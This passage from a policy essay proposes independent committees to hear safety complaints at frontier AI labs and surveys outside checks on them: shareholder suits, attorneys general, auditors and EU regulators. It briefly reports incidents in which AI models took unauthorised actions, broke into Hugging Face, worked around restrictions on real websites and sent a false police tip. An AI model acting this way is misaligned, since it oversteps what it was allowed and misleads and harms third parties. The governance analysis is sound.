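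Anthropic also decided how serious the incidents were, judging that they showed no new kind of misalignment and that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models did serious harm about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned against reading too much into the simulation. These judgments may well be right, but the company had an interest in reaching them, because it sells the models and was about to list its shares.

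Anthropic brought in METR to investigate independently, on broader terms than OpenAI had offered. METR would have eight weeks, with a possible extension, and could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees could share confidential information with it. This arrangement is much closer to what a special litigation committee's lawyers would expect, although Anthropic chose the investigator and negotiated the terms.

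The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic promised an in-depth analysis of that case too in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but the September assessment left it for later.

### The false police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed a different set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

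In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The September search might not have revealed the false murder tip, because Anthropic reported only that it had found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins. Filtering by severity is a reasonable way to search hundreds of millions of records, but it meant that Anthropic's own judgment of severity determined what outsiders heard about. A police department may consider a false murder tip more serious than an AI lab does.

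### Why labs hurry and hold back

The labs had good reasons to publish early. Anthropic wanted to disclose its incidents quickly and encouraged other labs to run similar checks. OpenAI released preliminary findings to help people defend their systems. If either had waited for a finished report, other companies might have kept running unsafe tests for weeks. But publishing early meant that both first accounts were incomplete, and Anthropic's was wrong on an important point.

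Some secrecy is also justified. A detailed account of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers, and OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaws its models had found. Reports may contain other companies' passwords or details of unreleased models. A company that publishes part of its lawyers' advice may have to hand over more of it in court, and Musk's lawyers objected that OpenAI had disclosed WilmerHale's work selectively. Employees may also speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published.

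Most of these reasons justify a delay or a few deletions, but not complete secrecy. Software makers eventually repair flaws, and a judge can read a confidential document without publishing it. Judges also decide for themselves what must stay secret. In the order about WilmerHale, Gonzalez Rogers refused most requests to seal documents and let Musk hide only one sentence in one filing.

### What a sceptical judge would have asked for

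A judge would have approved of much of what the labs did. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after it disclosed the attack, far faster than any of the Delaware committees, and both labs revealed facts that embarrassed them. Lawsuits still followed, including one that a group of nonprofits filed in November against OpenAI, Anthropic and three other developers. The nonprofits allege that the developers knowingly built technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. A lab's lawyers could cite such cases as a reason to disclose less next time.

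A judge would have wanted WilmerHale to provide a written finding on whether Altman misled the board, with the evidence for and against, and an account of the overseeing directors' ties. The obvious witnesses to the Hugging Face incident are the people who let the test continue on 27 June and those who restarted it on 7 July. A judge would want to know what they had seen, whom they told and what they thought would be lost by halting the test. The SSC would need to state what it knew before the attack. Someone other than Anthropic should have set the terms of its search and decided which incidents were serious enough to report.

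METR has asked labs for some of this access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators should be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. In a more thorough inquiry, they would also remove parts of the data and retrain the model to see whether its behaviour changes. These methods could show why a model misbehaved, but to find out why a manager ignored a warning, investigators need emails, interviews and the right to follow the evidence up to the chief executive.

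None of these inquiries gave critics a formal right to respond. WilmerHale interviewed members of the old board, and OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the technical investigation. But neither the old board members nor Hugging Face could question the investigators under oath or make them explain omissions, as the stockholders did at Oracle and Coinbase.

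## How would a committee for safety complaints work?

No one appears to have published a proposal for adapting special litigation committees to safety complaints at AI labs. *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs*, a research agenda, lists as an open question how to design committees that can offer "informed, independent and actionable" challenge. The design below is therefore new and untested, though many of its parts come from existing proposals or from medicine.

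### The nearest proposals

Many companies, especially banks, divide risk management among three groups. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, suggested that AI companies do the same. Research and product teams would manage the risks of what they build. Risk and compliance staff would support them and challenge their judgments. Internal auditors would check the work of both and report directly to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, added that the auditors could check whether a lab follows its safety framework and hear from whistleblowers.

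Internal auditors would be well placed to investigate a safety complaint, but not to judge it. They report to the board, whose members may have approved the release, and Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Schuett also found no good study of whether the three-group arrangement reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit, such as a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, but the survey measured how managers perceived risk.

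An outside ethics board would be further from management. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) describes how a company could appoint such a board, pay it and agree by contract to obey it. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, can overrule the company's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Other boards have failed. Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about two of the members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the ethics board's eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

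Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. Like OpenAI's SSC, that committee could end up hearing complaints about releases it had approved. An article in Lawfare proposes that labs set up internal courts, but these would decide how models should interpret ambiguous rules, not whether executives made the right decision. Delaware's procedure could add a test for removing conflicted reviewers and a right for the complainant to challenge the result.

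### Committees that can stop a clinical trial

Medicine already has data monitoring committees, groups of independent experts who examine a clinical trial's results as they come in. They advise the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, to continue, change or stop it. Often only the committee can see how patients on each treatment are doing, because that knowledge could bias the people running the trial. The US drug regulator's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2024), strongly recommends a committee when patients are at risk of death or serious illness.

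Some clinical trials set their stopping rules before they begin. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* is the protocol for a trial in patients whose bowel cancer has spread within the abdomen. The trial would end after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of those on the new treatment completed surgery, or if their rate of major complications was at least 20% higher than the other group's. Thresholds in a safety framework can work the same way, because people agree on them before they know which model will cross them or how much a delay would cost.

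Rules written in advance can also be too rigid. *Data monitoring committees* (DeMets, 2013) warned that these committees' charters were becoming like legal contracts, which members had to follow strictly even though experience showed this was often impossible. A lab should probably fix its deadlines and its test for conflicts in advance, but let the committee decide how to investigate.

Sponsors and investigators usually keep the final decision. In the bowel cancer trial, the organisers must tell an ethics committee if they don't follow the monitoring committee's advice. Under the *Study Protocol for Better Evidence for Selecting Transplant Fluids (BEST-Fluids)*, the investigators alone decide whether to stop the trial. *Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials*, however, says sponsors should never override a committee's recommendations.

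The comparison with AI is limited because a monitoring committee meets on a schedule, so nobody has to complain first, and it judges a treatment rather than the people who approved it. It can also compare deaths and complications between two groups of patients. A lab worried about a rare catastrophe may have no such data until it is too late, so its committee would have to rely on test results and argument.

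Committees can be too slow in medicine too. The FDA notes that a committee may be of little use in a short trial because the trial could end before it has reviewed anything. The FDA suggests planned pauses before patients receive a higher dose, or a single independent monitor who can act quickly. A lab could similarly pause before giving more customers access to a model and keep one reviewer on call.

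### Who can complain, and how much they must show

Unlike a derivative suit, a safety complaint should not require a financial stake, because the people at risk may have none. Any employee, contractor or outside tester should be able to complain, as should any person or company the model has harmed. SB 53's internal channel is much narrower, because it serves only certain employees.

Complainants also shouldn't be able to end the review by withdrawing, because the lab could then stop a valid complaint by paying the complainant or threatening their career. Once a committee has accepted a complaint, the committee should decide whether to continue.

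An employee should have to name the model, the decision, and the framework rule or risk at issue, and say what evidence supports the complaint. Outsiders should only have to describe what they saw and when, because the committee's staff can look up the rest in the lab's records. At this stage the committee should read ambiguous facts in the complainant's favour, as Delaware judges do.

The complaint would leave the ordinary chain if at least half of its usual reviewers were conflicted under the test suggested earlier for labs. Otherwise, those reviewers would have three days to answer it. The same test would apply to the directors, except that a large stake in the lab should count as a conflict. In a derivative suit, a director who owns a lot of stock usually benefits if the company recovers money, but in a safety complaint, the same director benefits if the model stays on sale while other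 people bear the risk. Small stakes shouldn't count, because hardly anyone inside the lab would qualify if they did.

### Choosing the members

The boards of Zapata and Coinbase already knew who was accused when they chose their committees. A lab should instead appoint a standing panel of perhaps nine outsiders before anyone complains, then choose three of them at random for each case so that the accused executives' colleagues can't pick the most forgiving members.

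Schuett and colleagues favour having a special committee choose an outside board's first members, who would then choose their successors. They would not let a company remove a member over a decision it disliked. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* recommends irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice. A single, longer term seems safer, because someone who hopes for renewal has a reason to please whoever grants it. The lab should also cover members' legal costs. DeMets notes that people on monitoring committees risk being sued, often without such protection.

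The draw should produce one technical expert, one person who has managed risk in another industry, and one lawyer or investigator. All three would disclose their ties, and both the complainant and the accused could object. If a tie came to light later, another panel member would take over and check the work done so far. Coinbase's committee had no replacement member, so one member's ties wasted a ten-month investigation.

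Under Delaware law, only directors can sit on a board committee that uses the board's powers, so an outside panel would need a contract with the lab. Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of ignoring the panel would be liability for breach of contract. The board could strengthen the arrangement by delegating its power over safety complaints, in advance, to whichever directors had no conflict of interest. Those directors would carry out the panel's orders unless they rejected an order within two days and published their reasons.

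### Investigators and access

The committee should choose its own law firm, unlike Carvana's committee, which hired a firm that management had recommended. It would also need people who can read test logs. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) favour combining an internal audit chief with outside specialists in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The internal auditors would know where the records are, and the specialists would have less to fear from the executives. During a case, the auditors should take instructions only from the committee, and none of them should have helped design the tests in dispute.

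Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information that auditors need. A committee investigating a disputed release would need all of them:

- **Structural:** organisation charts and board minutes, to find out who had the power to decide.
- **Procedural:** the written methods for running and scoring the tests.
- **Operational:** interviews, messages and incident records, to find out what people actually did.
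- **Technical:** test results, logs and access to the model.

The technical material carries the greatest security risk, but a lab can share it in stages. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside testing group, access to the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Investigators could also work on the lab's own computers in a closed environment that prevents copying.

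If the lab refuses to provide a record, the committee should assume the record supports the complaint. On the first day, the committee should also order the lab to preserve its records. Stanford Law School warns that AI systems that modify themselves can overwrite the evidence linking a model's output to a human decision, and recommends logs that nobody can alter.

### What the committee decides

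A special litigation committee asks whether a lawsuit serves the company's interests. Under that test, a lab could keep a dangerous model running if the victims were unlikely to sue. The new committee would instead ask whether the lab's decision met its safety framework and whether the risk was acceptable.

The framework question is mostly factual, so the committee should answer it without deferring to the executives. Some frameworks are vague, but published rulings would gradually settle what they mean, much as the internal court in the Lawfare proposal would for models' rules. A lab could still rewrite a rule after losing a case, but outsiders would see the change.

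Acceptable risk is harder to judge, and a committee that applied its own views would be taking over the management of the lab. It could ask the narrower question of whether the leaders had a written argument, based on the evidence available at the time, that would convince a competent expert with nothing to gain from the release. The safety cases that OpenAI now requires would help answer this. The committee should not consider the lab's lost revenue, but it should consider what users would lose if the lab withdrew the model, just as the FDA wants monitoring committees to look at a treatment's benefits alongside its harms.

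The committee would need to judge the decision to release a model separately from the risk the model poses now. New evidence can show that a model is too dangerous to keep running even though the decision to release it was sound, in which case the committee could clear the executives and still stop the model.

Once the complainant had given specific evidence of a breach, the burden of proof would also shift to the lab to show that it met the framework, because the lab holds the records. A complainant who accepts that the lab met its framework, but says the risk was still unacceptable, should have to show what the framework missed. The committee should require strong evidence before finding that a particular person hid a problem or lied about it, and should hear that person's reply first.

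### Three rulings in eight weeks

Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A seven-month investigation like Carvana's would last about two release cycles, and a ten-month one like Coinbase's nearly three. By the end, the lab might have relied on the same faulty test to release other models.

A lab could avoid this by separating what it needs to know immediately from what can wait. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid audit reviews that take six to eight weeks, and Anthropic gave METR eight weeks for its investigation. Eight weeks is about half a release cycle. The committee could issue two shorter rulings within that time:

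| | Interim ruling | First ruling | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | Day 3 | Day 14 | Day 56 |
| **Question** | Could the complaint be right, and could serious harm happen before day 14? | Did the release meet the framework, and is the risk acceptable now? | Who knew what, and why did the decision go wrong? |
| **Possible orders** | A hold on deployment, or limits on use, until day 14 | Continued limits, new tests or withdrawal | New procedures; a request that the board consider discipline |

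The bar for an interim hold should be low. Suppose limiting a model costs the lab $2 million a day, or $22 million over the 11 days between the first two rulings. Suppose also that, if the complaint is right, leaving the model unrestricted for those days carries a 1% chance of a cyberattack that does $20 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $200 million. The hold is then worth its cost if the complaint has more than an 11% chance of being right. No committee could estimate these numbers precisely, but it clearly shouldn't wait until the complaint is more likely right than wrong.

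### One complaint, day by day

The framework at the invented lab with nine directors forbids releasing a model that completes 50 or more of 100 hacking tasks until an outside firm has tested the safeguards. The head of safety reported a score of 46, and the lab released the model without an outside test. A month later, an engineer complains that the test software crashed during nine of the tasks, and that the safety team counted all nine as failures. The logs contain evidence that the model had completed seven of them, which would make the true score 53.

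The chief executive and the other two founders approved the release. Two of the four outside directors also approved it, after reading a two-page summary. The cloud supplier's executive depends on the chief executive for a large contract, and the investor owns a large stake in the lab. Seven of the nine directors are therefore conflicted, which leaves only two outside directors who can act on the committee's rulings.

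- **Day 0.** The panel member on call reads the complaint. The usual reviewers are the head of safety and the chief executive, so it goes straight to the committee. The lab must preserve its logs and messages. The draw selects a security researcher, a retired aviation regulator and a former judge.
- **Day 1.** The security researcher discloses recent paid work for the cloud supplier, and another technical expert takes over. The engineer and the lab both submit evidence. The chief executive says that thousands of businesses use the model every day.
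- **Day 3.** The committee has checked three of the nine logs, and all three support the engineer. It orders a hold on the model's ability to run commands on other computers, and on a planned launch in new countries. Customers can still use the model for writing and analysis.
- **Days 4–13.** Outside specialists rerun the nine tasks on the lab's computers, and the model completes seven. The engineer and the head of safety see the draft findings and respond in writing.
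- **Day 14.** The committee rules that the release breached the framework. The hold on running commands stays until an outside firm has tested the safeguards. The two unconflicted directors accept the ruling, and the lab publishes a one-page notice.
- **Day 33.** The outside firm has found a weakness in the safeguards, and the lab has fixed it. The committee lifts the hold.
- **Day 56.** The final report explains what went wrong. Two days before the launch, a tester had asked to rerun the crashed tasks. The head of safety refused because it would have delayed the launch, and did not tell the chief executive or the board about the crashes.

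The committee finds no evidence that the chief executive knew of the crashes. It tells the lab to rerun any test that crashes and to report crashes to the board. It lets the two directors decide whether to discipline the head of safety, because they can hear an employment case more fairly than a committee that has already criticised that person.

If the model had completed only two of the nine tasks, it would have scored 48. The committee would have lifted the hold by day 14, and the lab would have lost up to 11 days of some customers' business. The engineer would still have been right about the crashes, and the lab should not be able to punish someone for a reasonable complaint that turns out to be wrong.

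In a Caremark suit, a court would probably have dismissed the claims against the outside directors because they had been careless at worst. The committee can still find that the lab broke its own rule and have the problem fixed.

### Finding enough experts

Medicine has not solved this problem after decades of experience. DeMets described a serious shortage of people trained to monitor trials. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with 22 committee members, many of whom thought recruitment was somewhat exclusive. Only one had received specific training, and most had learned on the job. AI is a younger field, and most people who understand frontier models have worked for a lab, invested in one, or hope to do one or the other.

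But a committee of three needs only one such person. The others could be people like a former judge or aviation regulator, who can tell whether people followed a procedure and whether a witness is evading a question. Delaware courts also accept members who have merely met the accused at conferences or dinners. Several labs could share a panel, which Schuett and colleagues think could build expertise and reduce costs.

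Choosing academics or people from nonprofits would not remove every conflict of interest. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* argues that medicine has paid too little attention to the conflicts of noncommercial sponsors. A researcher whose grants depend on public alarm about AI also has an interest in the result and should disclose it.

### Grudges, rivals and delay

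The requirement for specific evidence would stop many complaints that rivals file to disrupt a launch or that employees file out of resentment. The member on call could reject a complaint that lacked such evidence, and a second panel member could review the rejection if the complainant asked. The committee could also refuse to hear the same complaint twice without new evidence. It should not reject a complaint because of who made it, since a resentful former employee may know which test failed.

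Even honest complaints can slow a lab down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the risk assessment. He argues that such a delay could have been in the company's interest. But a committee would usually act after a release, and it could limit one function instead of withdrawing the whole model.

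Executives could also try to delay the inquiry by handing over records slowly. The rule about missing records would discourage this, because the committee would decide on day 14 with whatever it had. The complainant would have deadlines too. In the Coinbase case, McCormick refused to consider the stockholder's three expert opinions because they arrived after the evidence closed.

### Keeping secrets

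A public ruling could show attackers how to get around a safeguard. Clinical trials offer a partial solution. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the organisers learn only whether the monitoring committee recommends continuing, not the interim results. A lab could likewise announce a hold immediately and explain it once engineers have fixed the problem.

In the long run, outsiders would need to see the committee's reasoning as well as its verdict to tell a careful committee from a compliant one. The lab should publish the final report within two weeks, with its own response. The lab could ask the committee to remove security details or other companies' information, but the committee should decide what to remove and say what kind of material is missing. The complainant's lawyer should be able to read the full version in confidence.

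### A committee that makes bad decisions look good

The most serious danger is that the committee makes the lab look responsible without changing anything. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for ethical principles that serve mainly as public relations. Staff may also check less carefully if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Schuett quotes "when there are several people in charge—no one really is" as a common criticism of dividing responsibility for risk.

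Some features of the design would make this harder. A member who disagreed could publish a dissent, and every report would have to state what the committee did not examine. The lab would publish how many complaints it received, how many reached a committee and how many led to an order. Like dismissal rates, these figures would be hard to interpret unless someone outside the lab also checked a sample of the cases.

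The lab could also abolish the panel or let its contract expire. Axon's board members resigned publicly when the company ignored them, which embarrassed Axon, but it had already announced the drones. To build trust in its panel, a lab could agree to give a year's notice before closing it and to let the panel finish any open cases.

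## Who outside the company could check the committee's work?

A lab that promises a year's notice before closing its safety panel could still close it next week unless someone outside the lab can enforce the promise. Special litigation committees have their work reviewed by a judge. McCormick rejected the Coinbase committee's request after the committee had spent ten months investigating. Under the design suggested earlier for labs, the unconflicted directors can reject the panel's order if they publish their reasons, and an engineer who finds those reasons weak has nowhere to appeal.

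A judge could fill that gap only if somebody had the right to bring the dispute to court.

### Who can sue at each lab

The nearest existing route is a derivative suit. It would not be an appeal against the directors' decision, because the stockholder would have to show that the directors broke a duty to the company, for instance by rejecting the panel's order when they knew that the release violated SB 53. Who can start such a suit depends on the company:

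| Company | Who can bring a derivative suit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet and Meta** | Anyone who held a share when the wrong took place | Courts presume that directors are independent, even if the founders elected them |
| **Anthropic** | The same, but enforcing its public purpose takes $2 million of stock | The stockholder must disqualify four of seven directors |
| **OpenAI Group** | Its stockholders, but enforcing its public purpose takes 2% of the shares while they are unlisted | Few outsiders own any |
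| **OpenAI Foundation** | Nobody, since it has no stockholders | The attorneys general must choose to act |
| **SpaceX** | Holders of at least 3% of the shares | The stake costs tens of billions of dollars |

Because Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs, shareholders must meet a special ownership threshold to sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. According to Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367* adds that the usual conditions for derivative suits still apply, so nobody can buy shares after the harm and then sue over it.

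A stock market listing therefore greatly reduces the stake stockholders need. At OpenAI's value when it restructured in 2025, a 2% stake would have cost about $10 billion. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, its stockholders have needed only $2 million of stock between them, which a pension fund or a few wealthy employees could hold.

A suit against directors for rejecting the panel's report would probably fail. Under the public benefit corporation statute, a director meets the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Directors who read the report, discussed it and rejected it would normally pass that test, even if the panel was right.

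A stockholder also needs evidence, and a report that the safety panel kept to itself might not be among the records that Delaware has let stockholders inspect since 2025. A lab that wants stockholders to be able to check the panel's work should have the panel formally deliver every report to the board.

Alphabet and Meta are easier to sue than their founders' control suggests. Neither is a PBC, so stockholders have no public purpose to enforce, but anyone with one share can bring an ordinary derivative claim, and Meta's stockholders took one over privacy as far as trial. The founders can't use their votes to end a lawsuit, but they could use them to move the company to another state. In a 2025 case about TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada, the Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should normally defer to such a decision unless the controlling stockholder gets a concrete benefit that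 the others don't.

Texas would suit a founder who wanted fewer lawsuits. According to Texas Lawbook, the state's Senate Bill 29 narrowed shareholders' inspection rights in 2025, made pleading requirements stricter and let companies require derivative plaintiffs to hold a minimum stake of up to 3% of the shares.

SpaceX chose the maximum threshold, 3%. The law professor Mohsen Manesh, writing in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), valued a 3% stake at roughly $37 billion. Fortune (2026) put it at $45 billion or more at the expected offering price. Smaller holders can combine their stakes, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so Fortune's conclusion that probably only Elon Musk could sue is slightly too pessimistic. According to the same filing, funds linked to the investor Antonio Gracias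 owned nearly 4% of the total shares before the offering, but Gracias is a SpaceX director.

Anyone who did reach 3% would sue without a jury in the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024. To win, they would have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. SpaceX also bans class actions and sends certain claims, mainly federal securities fraud, to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect challenges to these untested rules. Other companies may copy them anyway. Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware’s Newest Dilemma* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which two law professors expect mandatory arbitration to reshape corporate litigation, now that the Securities and Exchange Commission has dropped its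 opposition.

The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest to sue, although its committee has more power over releases than any other outside body at these labs. Under Delaware law, the state attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice describes in this case as "all of humanity". A nonprofit's directors can usually sue too, and California's attorney general sometimes authorises a private person to sue in the state's name, but ordinary members of the public cannot sue as beneficiaries. Musk got to trial by alleging that OpenAI had broken promises to him.

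### People without shares

If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients can sue the lab for their own injuries. That suit would seek compensation, usually after the harm, and the court would have no reason to ask whether a safety committee had investigated properly. The patients can't bring a derivative suit because they own no shares. The lab's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't help them either, because the Delaware statute requires directors to weigh outsiders' interests without creating a duty to those outsiders.

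On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop business practices that break another law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI joined, relies heavily on the companies' own statements. It quotes Anthropic's amended filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also cites the false police tip in Philadelphia, an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a model's use of vote data that the state of Georgia kept behind a paywall.

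The nonprofits argue that the companies' practices amount to a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), and they want the judge to bar further development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and developing superintelligence. No defendant had filed a response by the next day, and no ruling appears to have followed.

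The plaintiffs will first have to show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, a private party has been able to use this law only if it lost money or property because of the disputed practice. Campaign groups may still be able to sue, because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its own resources to counter the practice.

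Even if the nonprofits won their suit, complainants would not gain a way to check a lab's committee. The judge would be deciding whether five companies may go on building frontier models, rather than whether one of them handled one complaint honestly. If the suit survives the first motions, though, it could help indirectly by letting the nonprofits demand internal safety records that no stockholder has managed to obtain.

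### State attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware already supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, so they come closest to a permanent outside check. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), senior people from the for-profit company must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's board committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations, provide the contract that establishes the SSC's right to approve releases, and notify the office before materially changing the SSC's authority.

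OpenAI doesn't choose or pay the attorney general, so the office is more independent than any committee the company could appoint. But an elected official has some reason not to drive away a company that, according to the memorandum, benefits California's economy by more than a billion dollars a year and has committed to keeping its headquarters in the state. California nevertheless sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking.

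The attorney general can't use the agreement to take a model offline directly. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, the office has to persuade the San Francisco Superior Court. It would have a good case if OpenAI released a model that the SSC had halted. But if the SSC considered a complaint with only the mission in mind and got the answer wrong, OpenAI would not have broken the agreement, so the office would have nothing to enforce.

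The office would also struggle with technical disputes. OpenAI must pay for experts to help the office review major transactions, such as a change of control, about which the office gets 21 days' notice. The agreement doesn't require OpenAI to pay for experts to examine a model. The office's regular meetings with the company are private, and the public gets an annual report on the company's progress towards its mission, which doesn't rule on particular complaints.

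Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, but they could agree to weaken it. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure hindered a stock market listing.

Other states want a judge to impose outside oversight. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. In October eight more states sued, seeking among other things an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values. A judge who granted Florida's request would have to decide who would oversee OpenAI and what they could see, and so might create a safety panel backed by a court.

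### Auditors under the White House accord

Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

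The companies must therefore pick their auditors a month before anyone has settled the standard for the audits. Financial auditors can embarrass a company because accounting rules define what counts as a misstatement, and lenders or investors will notice if the auditors refuse to approve the accounts. Without a common standard, an auditor of an AI lab would have to judge the lab against whatever it had promised.

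An auditor who sees a lab's records every year could find things that no complainant would know to ask about. But the lab hires the auditor, much as Coinbase's committee hired a law firm that had other business with a defendant's companies. Because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor who found that executives had suppressed a complaint would probably have to rely on the board, the government or publicity to get it addressed.

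This makes auditors poor judges of a dispute but useful for checking the panel's work. The auditor could do the blind recheck of dismissed complaints suggested earlier and publish how often it disagreed with the panel. Someone other than management should decide whether to renew the auditor's contract, so that the auditor has less reason to favor management.

### The European Commission

Unlike the others, the European Commission has the legal power to act against a model. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as TNW reported that month.

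The AI Act also lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the Commission about a breach, and lets a panel of independent scientists alert it to a serious risk. The Commission can then demand documents and appoint experts to test the model. The lab can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, so here too a judge can reject it.

Users and engineers have no such right to a decision. They can send the Commission information, but it chooses what to pursue and when. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, which would be about five months after the models' break-ins. A complainant who wanted a running model put on hold would need that to happen far sooner.

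The Commission may also lack the power to review some of the most worrying incidents. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment, and some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's powers. A ruling on that point could matter more than the size of the fines, because if the exemption covers internal tests, the Commission, which is the strongest outside reviewer, would have to wait until a lab put a model on the market.

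### An arbitrator or a trust

A lab could also create its own outside check by using a contract or its charter to give someone the final say. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like a natural choice for that role.

But the people the Trust checks can overcome it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Before the listing, Fortune reported on a Harvard paper that found a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. These powers guard against bad decisions by the trustees, and the founders and employees would not easily agree to overrule them. But they might agree most readily when the trustees wanted to stop a profitable model.

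Enforcing a trust's decision would be another problem. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it said that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, but it did not mention complainants or the public.

An arbitrator could be harder to remove. In the contract that sets up its panel, a lab could give complainants the right to appeal to an arbitrator appointed by an outside body, and to enforce that right in court. If complainants couldn't enforce it, the lab and the panel could quietly agree to drop it.

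People who want companies to answer in public often distrust arbitration because the hearings are private, the decision may contain no reasons and courts seldom correct it. A contract can change much of that. As Manesh describes them, SpaceX's arbitration rules require a record of the hearing and a reasoned decision, apply ordinary rules of evidence and let a court overturn a decision for serious mistakes of law or fact. SpaceX wrote these rules to protect itself, but a lab could use most of them to protect complainants. The lab would need to choose the governing law carefully, because the US Supreme Court has held that companies can't contract for that kind of court review under the federal arbitration statute, while Texas allows it under its own.

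In the earlier example of the invented lab, the model's true score is 53 and the threshold is 50. The panel orders the hold to continue, but the two unconflicted directors reject the order, writing that the extra tasks were "not representative". The engineer appeals the same day, and the contract keeps the hold in place for ten days while the arbitrator decides.

The lab's published framework counts every task, so the directors have replaced its rule with one they prefer. The arbitrator restores the order without having to work out how dangerous the model is. If the directors had instead found that two of the specialists' reruns used the wrong software version, their objection would deserve an answer, and the arbitrator would send the question back to the panel with a deadline.

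Much the same process would work against a careless panel. An engineer whose complaint failed could appeal on the ground that a panel member had an undisclosed tie or that nobody interviewed the tester. A Delaware judge considers the same kinds of problems at the first step of Zapata review. The second step, in which the judge may apply the court's own business judgment, would work less well here because it would let one lawyer overrule the panel's technical expert on whether a risk was acceptable.

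### Candid reports and legal privilege

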